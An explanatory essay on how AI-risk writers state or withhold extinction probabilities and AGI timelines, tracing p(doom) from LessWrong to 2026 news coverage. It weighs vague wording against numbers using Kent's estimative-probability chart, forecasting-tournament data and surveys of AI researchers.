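# Why AI-risk writers publish or withhold explicit probabilities and dated forecasts

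## Which figures do AI-risk writers give, and what do they mean?

Many AI researchers and several heads of AI companies think AI could cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction. Some of them give a probability, such as 10% within ten years, or name a year by which they expect machines to match people at most intellectual work. Others give the same warning without figures. A small circle of online writers began trading such numbers in the 2000s. The practice spread to AI companies and newspapers in 2023 and reached a mass audience in September 2026.

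On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, after three years of research there and at its rival OpenAI. In a post on X he accused both firms of gambling with people's lives, and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that executives choose milder words for the press. Coxon gave no probability, but Evan Hubinger gave one when he publicly agreed with him. Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend. CBS News, in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, quoted him as writing "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and, as his personal view, "it is >10% within the next decade." He narrowed the claim in a follow-up, which Hindustan Times reprinted in *Who are Jacob Coxon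 and Evan Hubinger?*. He rates the risk from present models as low, and worries instead about superintelligence, AI smarter than the ablest people, arising once AI systems improve themselves.

The next day Victoria Derbyshire of the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning, about the figure. He said that "nobody knows how to estimate it" and, in the same answer, that "a 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate", as NDTV Profit reported in *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'*. He also thought it very foolish to assume a risk as low as 1%, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*. When Derbyshire repeated the 10% figure to him, he confirmed it.

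By then Coxon's post had drawn over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and some news reports were already getting details of the forecast wrong. The Los Angeles Times, in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, quoted Hubinger's ten years correctly in the body of the article, but its summary gave the researchers' estimate as more than 10% for extinction "this decade", which has only about four years left. A Chinese report, 凤凰网科技's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), credited the 10% to Coxon. The original wording is also ambiguous, because a 10% chance that AI *could* kill everyone is, taken literally, a weaker claim than a 10% chance that it *will*. Reporters took Hubinger to mean the stronger claim, and he probably did.

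### What kind of number this is

A figure such as 10% is a *credence*, or subjective probability, meaning a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a number from 0 to 1 or as a percentage. Nobody can calculate it from past cases, because there is no record of earlier civilisations that built superintelligence and what share of them died. When the claim is that AI will cause an existential catastrophe (extinction, or some ruin just as permanent), people call the credence *p(doom)*, after the mathematical notation P(A) for the probability of A.

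A *timeline* is a forecast of when a stated capability will arrive. People ask most about *AGI*, artificial general intelligence, which is roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Definitions differ enough that a date means little without one. A careful timeline spreads probability over years. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2032 and 80% by the end of 2045. Her *median date* is 2032, the year by which she thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. If a newspaper shortens this to "AGI by 2032", it leaves out the 50% chance she gives to a later arrival.

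When AGI will arrive is also a separate question from how dangerous it will be. Someone can expect AGI in 2028 and no catastrophe, or expect it in 2070 and think it will kill everyone. In practice, speakers mix the two. In the *Newsnight* interview, as 凤凰网科技 retold it, Hinton gave a timeline for the catastrophe itself, with no probability attached. He said the window, which he once put at 30 to 50 years and later at 10 to 20, might now be 10 years or less.

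A *conditional forecast* gives a probability on the assumption that some other condition holds, as in "a 30% chance of losing control of AI if no government intervenes". A *resolution criterion* is a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding whether the forecast event has happened. "AGI by 2032" has no such rule until somebody specifies which test counts and who runs it.

Hinton is also the best-known example of someone with two sincere estimates of the same risk. In June 2024, in a question-and-answer session with METR, an organisation that tests AI models, he said he thinks the risk is more than 50%. He explained that he does not usually say so because other people think it is lower, and that about 10 to 20% seems plausible once he takes into account the opinions of everyone he knows. The figure above 50% is his *independent impression*, the estimate he reaches from his own reasoning alone.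 The 10 to 20% is his *all-things-considered view*, which also accounts for other people's opinions and the chance that he is wrong.

Which of Hinton's two figures to quote depends on the purpose. Anyone averaging several experts' views needs his independent impression, which is above 50%, because his 10 to 20% already includes his colleagues' opinions and the average would count them twice. The 10 to 20% is the figure to quote for the odds Hinton would act on. Published sources rarely make clear which kind of figure they are quoting. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes only the figure above 50%, while Axios printed only the 10 to 20%.

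### How "p(doom)" got into the newspapers

The earliest known use of the term "p(doom)" is in a comment that the programmer Tim Tyler left in May 2009 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning well, where many members worried about AI long before the concern was common. In 2010 he used the term again as a jibe, writing that an organisation that wants your dollars to save the world may not be the place to ask about p(DOOM).

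The next known use of the term came a decade later, in late 2021, when Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used it in a series of discussions that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Yudkowsky's organisation) held. It is unclear whether he had picked it up somewhere or invented it again.

The term "p(doom)" came into general use after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, began to warn the public. Interviewers began asking for a number. In March 2023, a CBS interviewer asked Hinton for the chance of AI wiping out humanity. He laughed and put it "somewhere between, um, naught percent and 100 percent", according to the transcript in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*. By December, Kevin Roose was explaining the term to *New York Times* readers as Silicon Valley's grim new metric. In 2024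 the Australian rock band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard named its record label after it.

### The range of answers

People answer the question in very different styles, and the style is often as telling as the number.

| Who | When | Answer | What the answer covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | over 10% | AI kills all humans within the next decade |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | 2023 | 70% | "AI doom", no period given |
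| Jan Leike, alignment researcher | 2023 | between 10% and 90% | p(doom), left undefined |
| Holden Karnofsky, former head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy | August 2022 | between 10% and 90% | AI takeover, if transformative AI comes very soon |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | October 2025 | above zero | "big enough to take seriously" |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | February 2024 | above zero | worth researching very carefully |
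| Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta | April 2024 | below 0.01% | less likely than an asteroid wiping people out |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | undated | over 95% | catastrophe from superhuman AI |

The original wording changes how several of these figures read. Leike's range came from his interviewer, who said he had not spent much time trying to pin down his own p(doom) precisely but guessed it was above 10% and below 90%. Leike replied that he would probably give that range too, according to the exchange quoted in *If Anyone Builds It*. Karnofsky was commenting on how sure a person can reasonably be, not strictly stating his own odds. He wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone confident enough to go under 10% or over 90%, and he limited the remark to a scenario in which transformative AI arrives very soon.

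Lists of p(doom) usually print a number beside Yudkowsky's name. The title of his book makes a conditional claim (*if* anyone builds it). His site corrects a remark by Hinton that put Yudkowsky's confidence at 99.999%, and calls that level of confidence insane.

Altman's "above zero" rules out almost nothing. He and LeCun are at opposite ends of the public argument, but LeCun's 0.01% is also above zero, so their answers don't strictly contradict each other. The wide ranges also rule out fairly little. Leike's 10 to 90% includes Kokotajlo's 70%, and it would also include a figure of 15% from someone much calmer. Leike's answer does exclude confidence in either direction, so he disagrees with both LeCun and Yudkowsky.

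### Why two figures seldom compare

*Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, published by IBTimes Australia in September 2026, groups estimates of different outcomes together as "different numbers on the same claim". It lists Hinton's 10%, Hubinger's figure above 10%, a range of 10 to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and Yudkowsky's near-certainty. Hubinger's figure was for the death of every human within ten years. Amodei's upper figure, as he gave it to Axios in 2025, was a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes much less severe than everyone dying.

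In *Stop talking about p(doom)* (January 2024), Isaac King complains that people use the term for many different probabilities. A speaker may mean the chance that AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years, or within 80 to 200 years. Others may mean the chance that people die shortly after AGI, given that somebody builds it, or shortly after superintelligence, given that somebody builds that. King estimates that there are about ten more meanings. The same person may give each a very different probability, so two people who compare only their figures may sound far apart when they agree completely, or sound alike when they disagree.

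One writer's figures can differ because they refer to different outcomes. On 3 May 2023, a *Fortune* headline reported that Paul Christiano, OpenAI's former top safety researcher, saw a "10 to 20% chance" of an AI takeover that leaves many or most humans dead. An *Independent* headline the same day gave his estimate as a 50% chance of "doom". Both are consistent with a list of estimates Christiano had published six days earlier. He put 20% on most humans dying within ten years of the building of powerful AI, and 46% on humanity having "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" in the same period. At least 26 of those 46 percentage points therefore cover futures in which most people are still alive.

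A p(doom) figure depends on what the writer counts as doom. If doom means extinction, someone who expects AI to kill nearly everybody but keep a few thousand people for study could have a p(doom) close to zero. Writers also disagree about a future in which nobody dies and people live comfortably forever, but machines make all the important decisions. Some count that as doom because humanity has lost nearly everything it might have become, while others would call it a fairly good result. The expected cause can also be misunderstood. A person with a high figure may be thinking of terrorists who use AI to design a virus, and a listener may hear a prediction that the machines will rebel.

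Differing or missing time periods make the figures just as hard to compare, as Hinton's statements show. Fortune quoted him giving 10 to 20% for AI taking over, with no period, and calling it a "wild guess". *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, in The Conversation, gave his 10 to 20% as the chance of extinction within three decades. At a conference session that Digital Watch summarised in *Are we creating alien beings?*, he gave 20% for catastrophic harm within 20 years and described his estimates as "all just gut feelings". On *Newsnight* he gave 10% within one decade.

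If each risk is spread evenly over its period, 10 to 20% over thirty years comes to between 3.5% and 7% per decade, and 20% over twenty years to about 10.6%. The *Newsnight* 10% is therefore much worse than the thirty-year figure and about level with the twenty-year one, though it sounds like the mildest of the set. Hinton never claimed that the risk is spread evenly, and the outcomes are not identical, so this comparison only shows how much the time period matters. "This century" causes a smaller problem of the same kind, since some people mean the years to 2100 and others the next hundred years. Other forecasts start from an event instead of a date. Christiano's ten years begin when somebody builds powerful AI. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, spoke in 2011 of extinction within a year of something like human-level AI, and guessed "maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Neither figure gives odds for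 a particular calendar year without a forecast of when that AI will arrive.

Bengio's estimate is a good one for seeing what a condition does, because he described how he built it. In July 2023 he put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 20%. Among his inputs were a 50% chance that AI reaches human level within a decade, and a better-than-even chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn the technology against humanity at scale. If all the danger runs through that first event, the rule for conditional probability gives

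P(catastrophe | human-level AI within a decade) = 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40.

So Bengio could have answered "20%" or "40%" while holding the same views. If he says 20% and a colleague says 40%, they may still agree.

These probabilities usually depend most on what people do about the danger. One participant in the LessWrong debate over the term put the chance that any human is alive in a hundred years at 7%, and at 98% if all AI research were to stop. At the low end, a software developer who goes by the name 15 wrote in September 2026 that extinction from AI by 2100 has less than a 1% chance because humanity will always find ways to intervene. That figure combines a forecast about AI with one about human conduct, and readers can't separate the two from the number alone. Yudkowsky's remedy, quoted in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, is to ask for "action-conditional doom", the chance of catastrophe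 given a particular course of action. *If Anyone Builds It* similarly calls for several probabilities, each assuming a different response from society, instead of one.

Dates for AGI have similar problems. Two forecasters who say "2030" may have different machines in mind, or one may be giving a median and the other the single most likely year. One may also be assuming that no war or law delays AGI. These problems are easier to fix for dates, though, because people can define a capability and then check for it.

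Finally, a speaker may not intend the number as an estimate. In October 2026 Hinton again gave a 10 to 20% chance of extinction over the coming decades, after Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, complained that the figure had no scientific basis. Hinton told the *Guardian*, in an interview retold by DoNews in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, that he was not predicting anything and wanted to convey that something extremely serious might really happen. If somebody told you a car had a 10% chance of rolling over, he said, you would not get in.

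## Why state a number at all?

Hinton's car comparison only works with the number. Most people would walk rather than ride in a car with a 10% chance of rolling over, but any car might roll over, so a warning that this one might gives nobody a reason to stay out. Writers who publish figures about AI likewise complain that phrases such as "a real risk" or "could kill us all" are too vague to act on. The classic version of this complaint comes from a Cold War intelligence office.

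### What people hear in a vague phrase

In March 1951 American intelligence analysts told policymakers that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the senior CIA analysts responsible for the wording, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65/35 in favour of an attack. This shocked the official, who, like his staff, had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates for their odds. Although they had all agreed on the wording, their answers ranged from 20/80 to 80/20.

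Kent and a colleague drew up a chart that tied five phrases to numbers. "Almost certain" meant 93%, "probable" 75%, "chances about even" 50%, "probably not" 30%, and "almost certainly not" 7%. The last phrase allowed about 5 points either way, so it covers a 10% chance of human extinction. Someone who shares Hinton's estimate could therefore report, correctly by Kent's chart, that AI will almost certainly not kill everyone, which would reassure readers. Kent noticed the same problem at 30%, and admits in a footnote that "improbable" sounds far too negative for an important event and that the writer will need a few more words.

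The chart never became official. Some of Kent's colleagues laughed at it. Others, whom he called the "poets" (he counted himself among the "mathematicians"), thought it gave language a bogus precision. In a later introduction to Kent's essay, the CIA conceded that his efforts to quantify such judgments did not prevail. But a companion article, David Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, supports his diagnosis. Wark surveyed how people understood these terms and found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents, and much disagreement on the others.

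Ten years after the Yugoslav estimate, a phrase of this kind played a part in a military disaster, as *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts. President Kennedy had asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to assess a plan for Cuban exiles to overthrow Fidel Castro. Among themselves the Chiefs put its chances at about 30%, but in their written report they told Kennedy it had "a fair chance of success". The report's author thought people would take this to mean "not too good". Kennedy took it to mean the odds were favourable, and authorised the Bay of Pigs invasion.

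Kent suspected that vagueness also suits the person writing. He wrote that analysts hate the moment of decision and look for an expression that seems definite but absolves them of responsibility. The psychologist Philip Tetlock similarly complains that hardly anyone holds pundits to account because their forecasts are so vague. In a *Financial Times* column of September 2026, the economist Tim Harford gives the invented example of a prophecy that the economy of Ruritania "may soon be facing a currency crisis". It sounds authoritative, but nobody can say what counts as a crisis or when "soon" ends. Tetlock's remedy is to tie the forecast to something objective and set a deadline. To measure accuracy, researchers usually need a clearly described event and a numerical probability, but *Using Inferred Probabilities to Measure the Accuracy of Imprecise Forecasts* points out that most published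 forecasts are vague about both.

Coxon gives his warning about AI a deadline, the end of the decade, but he says only that disaster "could" happen by then. If everyone is still alive in 2031, he can say that the danger was real and people were lucky. Hubinger will be able to say the same about his 10% in 2036, and a single figure like that is hard to score. But 10% is at least different from 1% and 50%, so people who hold those views know they disagree with him.

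### How much accuracy the words lose

Someone who prefers words to numbers can answer that the extra precision is imaginary. Friedman and colleagues quote a question from a leading textbook on intelligence about what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". If forecasters can't tell the two apart, a number such as 70% is more precise than their judgment, and "likely" would be more honest.

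Friedman and colleagues tested this on forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a team that competed in tournaments sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 volunteers made 888,328 forecasts, all in percentages, on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. The researchers rounded each forecast to the middle of a broad category, as if the forecaster had used a phrase instead of a number, and checked whether this made the forecasts less accurate.

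They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 60% to an event scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if it happens and (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 if it doesn't. The researchers tried several levels of coarseness. Phrases like "we believe" divide the scale into only two categories, so every forecast becomes 25% or 75%. Low, medium and high confidence divide it into three, and official lists of probability phrases usually divide it into seven.

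The table shows how much worse the scores became, on average across the questions. *Superforecasters* were the 2% with the best results each year.

| Forecasters | Brier score before rounding | Loss with seven equal categories | Loss with three | Loss with two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.153 | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.136 | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
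| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Most people's forecasts lose very little accuracy when they use seven well-chosen phrases instead of numerical probabilities. They lose a lot when they use only two categories, and the best forecasters lose the most because their numbers contain the most information.

The enormous percentages in the last row are averages, which a few questions can inflate. If a superforecaster gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen, her score is 0.0004. Rounding her forecast up to 25% makes it 0.0625, about 156 times worse, though both scores are good. The superforecasters' median loss with two categories was lower, at 141.7%.

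Rounding can also reduce the penalty for overconfidence. If the 2% event does happen, the same forecaster scores 0.96 without rounding and 0.56 with it. This effect seems to have mattered in the tournament. For forecasts below about 14% or above about 86%, rounding to seven categories made the average score across all forecasters 3.4% worse but the median score 0.5% better. Under logarithmic scoring, where confident mistakes carry a heavier penalty, rounding improved both the average and the median. Superforecasters still lost accuracy. LeCun's 0.01% and Yudkowsky's 95% both lie in these outer ranges, where extra precision helps ordinary forecasters least.

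The tournament questions were also short-term. Forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before a question closed, and no question ran for several years. A person who can tell 60% from 70% on next quarter's Chinese growth may be unable to do so on human extinction by 2036. Still, the study shows that judgments made without a formula can hold more information than the usual phrases convey. The skill was also fairly ordinary. An hour of training in probability improved it, and education and numeracy made no detectable difference once the researchers controlled for forecasting skill.

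The average superforecaster could reliably distinguish about eleven levels of probability, each roughly nine percentage points wide. That supports saying 10% rather than 20%, but gives much less support to saying 11% rather than 12%. *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, an essay from the effective altruism movement, argues against rounding even for ordinary forecasters, because the error carries forward into later calculations. Rounding 12% to 10%, for example, makes any estimate that multiplies by it a sixth too low. This is a good reason to keep the extra digit in a spreadsheet, though a newspaper reader loses little without it.

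### When the number changes a decision

Suppose a safety measure costs 1 unit and halves the chance of a disaster that would cost 100. If the chance of disaster is *p*, the measure prevents an expected loss of

½ × *p* × 100 = 50*p*.

Two officials with the same values can make opposite decisions after reading the same expert if the expert gives no number. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 million and would save $50 million if a disaster occurred, so it pays for itself if the probability of disaster is above 2%. The expert tells both officials that there is "a real risk". One takes this to mean 1%, calculates an expected saving of $0.5 million, and rejects the measure. The other takes it to mean 20%, calculates an expected saving of $10 million, and approves it.

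The example also shows when precision is unnecessary. Nobody deciding on this measure needs to know whether the risk is 10% or 20%, because both are far above the 2% threshold. If the measure cost 7 units, the threshold would be 14%, and the decision would depend on which figure was right. An official who accepts the stated costs but rejects the measure at its original cost is acting as though the risk were below 2%, even if she never gives a figure. Friedman and colleagues make the same point about foreign policy, where nobody can sensibly support a dangerous plan without believing its chance of success is high enough to justify it.

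Liron Shapira uses p(doom) mainly to find out where people disagree. He hosts *Doom Debates*, an online show where he asks each guest for their number. He concedes that if everyone answered between 10% and 90%, arguing over 30% versus 70% would waste a discussion. But he says more than a third of his guests don't accept that range. Some object to giving such a probability at all, and others answer with something like 0.1%. His favourite example is a debate between Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns against building superintelligence, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst who once advised the Trump White House on AI. Shapira thinks the debate became much clearer once Tegmark said over 90% and Ball said under 0.1%. In the safety-measure example above, Tegmark would buy the measure and Ball would not, even if they agreed about every cost.

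Shapira thinks the two men's policies differ *because* their probabilities do. That is plausible, but one debate can't show it, since a person who dislikes regulation for other reasons may also find it comfortable to believe that the risk is tiny. The two figures also don't show which step of the argument the men disagree about, but they give the host a place to start asking. Similarly, a participant in a forecasting contest on extinction risks said that arguing over a carefully defined p(doom) had frustrated him but taught him that the main disagreement was over whether AI would transform the world this century at all.

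Asking for a number can also get a straight answer from people who have grown tired of giving one. A commenter on LessWrong describes AI safety researchers who are so cheerful in conversation that they seem optimistic, though some think it more likely than not that everyone will die. When asked how high the risk is, they say "high", but a climate scientist would say the same about climate change. Asking for a probability usually reveals what they think.

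People who doubt that AGI is near have also found vagueness unhelpful. One writer on an effective altruism forum thinks AGI in the near future is extremely unlikely and regards any precise forecast of it as an illusion. He at first refused to put odds on it, but gave in when he realised that being unspecific made his view harder to communicate, since "extremely unlikely" might mean 5% to one reader and one in a million to another. He judged it as improbable as a third-party candidate winning the American presidency, and put both at 0.1%. He later recalculated the candidate's chances and moved his AGI figure to 0.02%, though his opinion of AGI hadn't changed.

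The writer revised his estimate by a factor of five without changing his mind, which shows how loosely such a small number reflects his belief. He says most people have little feel for the difference between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000. But stating a number did prevent the misunderstanding he was worried about, which was that he meant 5%.

### Probabilities for events that happen once

Some critics think no probability of extinction from AI can be right, however useful it might be. If an urn holds 400 white balls and 600 black ones, the chance of drawing white is 40%, and anyone can check this by drawing balls, but nobody can check a probability of extinction that way. John Stuart Mill thought probability judgments had no real value without a large body of reliable data. John Maynard Keynes wrote of matters with no scientific basis for a calculation, "We simply do not know." Bayesians,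 who treat probabilities as credences, reply that people hold beliefs about unrepeatable events and can report them. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) gives Greece leaving the eurozone as an example of such an event, and notes that policy decisions already rely on beliefs of this kind.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and publishes his own forecasts, makes the Bayesian case in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). He argues that nobody objects if the head of a space mission says people are unlikely to reach Mars by 2050. But reaching Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then is also unlikely, and she will want to distinguish the three. To do so in words, she needs a different phrase for each likelihood and a listener who knows how the phrases rank. Percentages make these distinctions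 more simply, and a space agency might well plan differently for 5% than for 25%.

Others object that giving a number implies more knowledge than the speaker has. Alexander replies that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not how much evidence lies behind it. He gives three cases in which the right probability of heads is 50%: a fair coin, a coin you know is biased but not in which direction, and an unknown process whose two outcomes a stranger has labelled "heads" and "tails" without telling you which is which. You know a great deal about the fair coin and almost nothing about the unknown process, but the probability is the same. Ordinary words work this way too. A philosopher who has studied the question all his life and a teenager who has considered it for two seconds may both say they aren't sure whether God exists. Alexander says that if you want to know how much thought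 lies behind the answer, you can ask.

A newspaper reader who sees "10%" can't ask how firm the estimate is, as they could in conversation. This matters because new evidence should move some estimates much more than others. Ten heads in a row should barely change your mind about a coin you know to be fair, but should change it a great deal about a coin you know to be biased in an unknown direction. *Use resilience* recommends that forecasters give a precise estimate and say separately how far they expect it to move.

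Alexander's best evidence is that some people are demonstrably good at estimating probabilities. Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a strong record, might tell a client that there is a 17% chance of Joe Biden being impeached. If events to which the team gives 17% happen about 17% of the time, that figure is informative in a way that an arbitrary 38% would not be. An oil trader who relied on Samotsvety's figures would do better over the years than one who picked numbers at random. An estimate should also change as news comes in. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023 rose from 34% on 15 December 2021 to 45% on 28 January 2022 and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. On 28 January, President Biden had called an invasion a "distinct possibility", a phrase that Kent had listed as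 an evasion nearly sixty years earlier.

If someone still insists that such a number isn't *really* a probability, Alexander offers to call it a "shmrobability" and use it in exactly the same way. He then gives his own shmrobabilities, including 66% for people landing on Mars before 2050 and 20% for AI destroying all humans before 2100. He has shown that a one-off event can have a useful probability, which is enough to answer Mill, but he needs a separate argument that his own 20% is useful. The 17% was credible because of a record on questions of the same sort, and nobody has a record on extinctions.

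He addresses the objection that AI is harder to forecast than elections or rockets. He agrees that people should hold such figures more lightly, but thinks a probability is still the best way to express a lightly held opinion. He argues that someone with no knowledge would have to say 50%, and that if this sounds absurd, it is because everyone knows something relevant. For example, most technologies don't destroy the world, but AI seems likelier to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. Weighing such considerations leads to an estimate, and stating it doesn't imply a claim to expertise.

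*Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, by the hosts of the podcast *Increments*, answers each of his arguments and objects particularly to the 50%. That figure is his weakest step, because it depends on how many possibilities are listed. If the only two are destruction and survival, complete ignorance gives 50% to each. Adding a third, in which people survive but lose control of their future, lowers each to 33%. Alexander's argument loses little without this step, since he thinks nobody is completely ignorant about the outcome. It is harder to tell whether people know enough to distinguish a 1% risk from a 20% one.

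Kent favored stating odds and objected to people who had odds in mind but hid them. He would still have allowed some forecasters to decline. When a matter was very important but nobody could estimate its chances, he used the word "possible", without a modifier such as "serious" or "distinct", to tell readers that they should make contingency plans.

### Readers differ over numbers too

Kent also conceded, though he said he deplored it, that there are probably as many poets among readers as among writers, and that these readers will miss a careful figure however clearly the writer puts it. A critic of p(doom) on LessWrong thinks the number can do more harm than a vague phrase. People can tell that "I'm worried about AI" is imprecise, but "My p(doom) is 40%" sounds exact, so they may never notice that they mean different things by it. A writer can fix this by stating the outcome and the period,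 as Hubinger did. The phrase "a serious risk" needs those details too, and even with them it leaves the odds unclear.

Even when people agree on which outcome a probability refers to, they can react to the same figure in opposite ways. In November 2023 Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, the American competition regulator, said on the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork* that her p(doom) was 15%. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025) also reports this figure. Khan presented it as an optimist's answer, but it is close to the one-in-six chance of dying in a round of Russian roulette.

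The listeners who were horrified by Khan's 15% and those who felt reassured had all heard the same number, and could argue about whether it was tolerable. Someone who prefers words could take their disagreement as proof that the number settled nothing. But had Khan said only that she was an optimist about AI, few listeners would have guessed that she meant a 15% chance of doom.

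## Do the estimates rest on enough evidence?

Khan's listeners could argue about whether 15% was tolerable without asking how she had arrived at it. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor mention her figure in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) as an example of a wider problem. They think experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then interpret as vague fears again.

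The two of them write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing on Earth within ten years, nobody would believe it without seeing the evidence. But people tend to trust a number more than a phrase, because most of the probabilities they meet, in insurance for example, come from a tested method. A guess about AI written as a percentage looks just like an insurer's estimate.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments acting on forecasts of AI risk. They largely agree with Scott Alexander that unique events can have probabilities, and they don't mind companies or academics making such forecasts. A tipster who gives odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to explain them, because people can ignore him. But a government that forbids developers to release AI models for anyone to download makes them give something up, so it owes them a justification that reasonable people could not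 reject. It depends on the forecasters for that justification.

Even a low probability of extinction can justify drastic action. In a world of eight billion people, a 1% chance means 80 million expected deaths, and the harm from almost any restriction on AI looks small by comparison.

### Three ways to justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor say the only known ways for a forecaster to convince a sceptic are induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, and personal judgment.

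Insurers price a driver's policy by induction, counting the accidents of similar drivers, who form the *reference class*. Somebody has to decide which drivers are similar, but that choice might change the estimate by only about 20%. The choice matters more for an event such as Greece leaving the eurozone, which Tetlock suggests comparing with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI is much further from any precedent. People have compared it to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. A forecaster can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligence, or whether people would lose control of it.

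Their example of deduction is Sherlock Holmes, who announces before a stakeout that the chance of catching his suspect is exactly two-thirds. He can be this precise because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a jewel hidden in one of them and is otherwise predictable, but few real situations are this simple.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept estimates of the risk of extinction from an asteroid impact, even though no one has ever seen a large impact. A sceptic can check each step behind these estimates. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, which show how quickly impacts become rarer as their energy rises. They can extend that relationship to estimate the rate of large ones, then use data from nuclear weapons tests and some physics to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies with dust and ruin agriculture worldwide.

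Even plenty of data would not be enough to estimate extinction risk reliably without an understanding of the process behind the data. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years, whose death tolls follow a clear mathematical curve. Extending that curve until one attack kills everybody gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction from terrorism in the next fifty years. He advises readers not to take this figure very seriously. The death tolls in the data cover three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation needs another seven, so a slight bend in the curve could make the answer a thousand times smaller, and nothing in the nature of terrorism prevents such a bend.

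Forecasters have tried to work out how much computing power AGI would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a human brain, and then estimating how much a brain uses. Narayanan and Kapoor consider both steps far shakier than the assumptions behind estimates of asteroid risk. Even if both steps were sound, they would help predict when AGI might arrive, but not whether people could control it.

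One of their readers noticed another difference between asteroids and AI. An asteroid's path doesn't depend on people, so astronomers can calculate the risk if nobody intervenes and then estimate the value of a mission to deflect it. AI risk has no such baseline because only people can create the danger. Customers also want products that follow instructions, so companies already try to make their systems controllable.

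That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call feelings dressed up as numbers. A forecaster with a good record can sometimes ask for trust without giving reasons, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no record can demonstrate skill at judging events this rare.

### How far the experts disagree

If the experts' judgment reflected hidden knowledge, their estimates should move closer together once they shared their reasoning. The Forecasting Research Institute tested something like this in late 2022 with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. AI experts and superforecasters spent months estimating the chances of various disasters, writing down their reasons and trying to change one another's minds. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to see who was right, so they rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts and paid them for being persuasive.

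AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed many more people. In December 2024 it invited 19,874 researchers who had published at leading AI venues to take a survey, and it released the results in September 2026. About 10% replied, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), leaving 1,580 usable responses after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. The table compares the two exercises, using survey quartiles from a newsletter by the commentator Richard Hanania.

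| Who answered | Outcome | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | too close to zero to read off the chart | 0.38% | 1% |
| AI experts, 2022 | the same | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no date given | 1% | 10% | 25% |

The survey asked about a wider range of outcomes and set no deadline, so its answers should be higher. Even so, a quarter of the researchers said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more, with answers as high as 100%. In the tournament, the experts' upper quartile was at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower quartile. The organisers reported that few minds had changed, "even among the most active participants".

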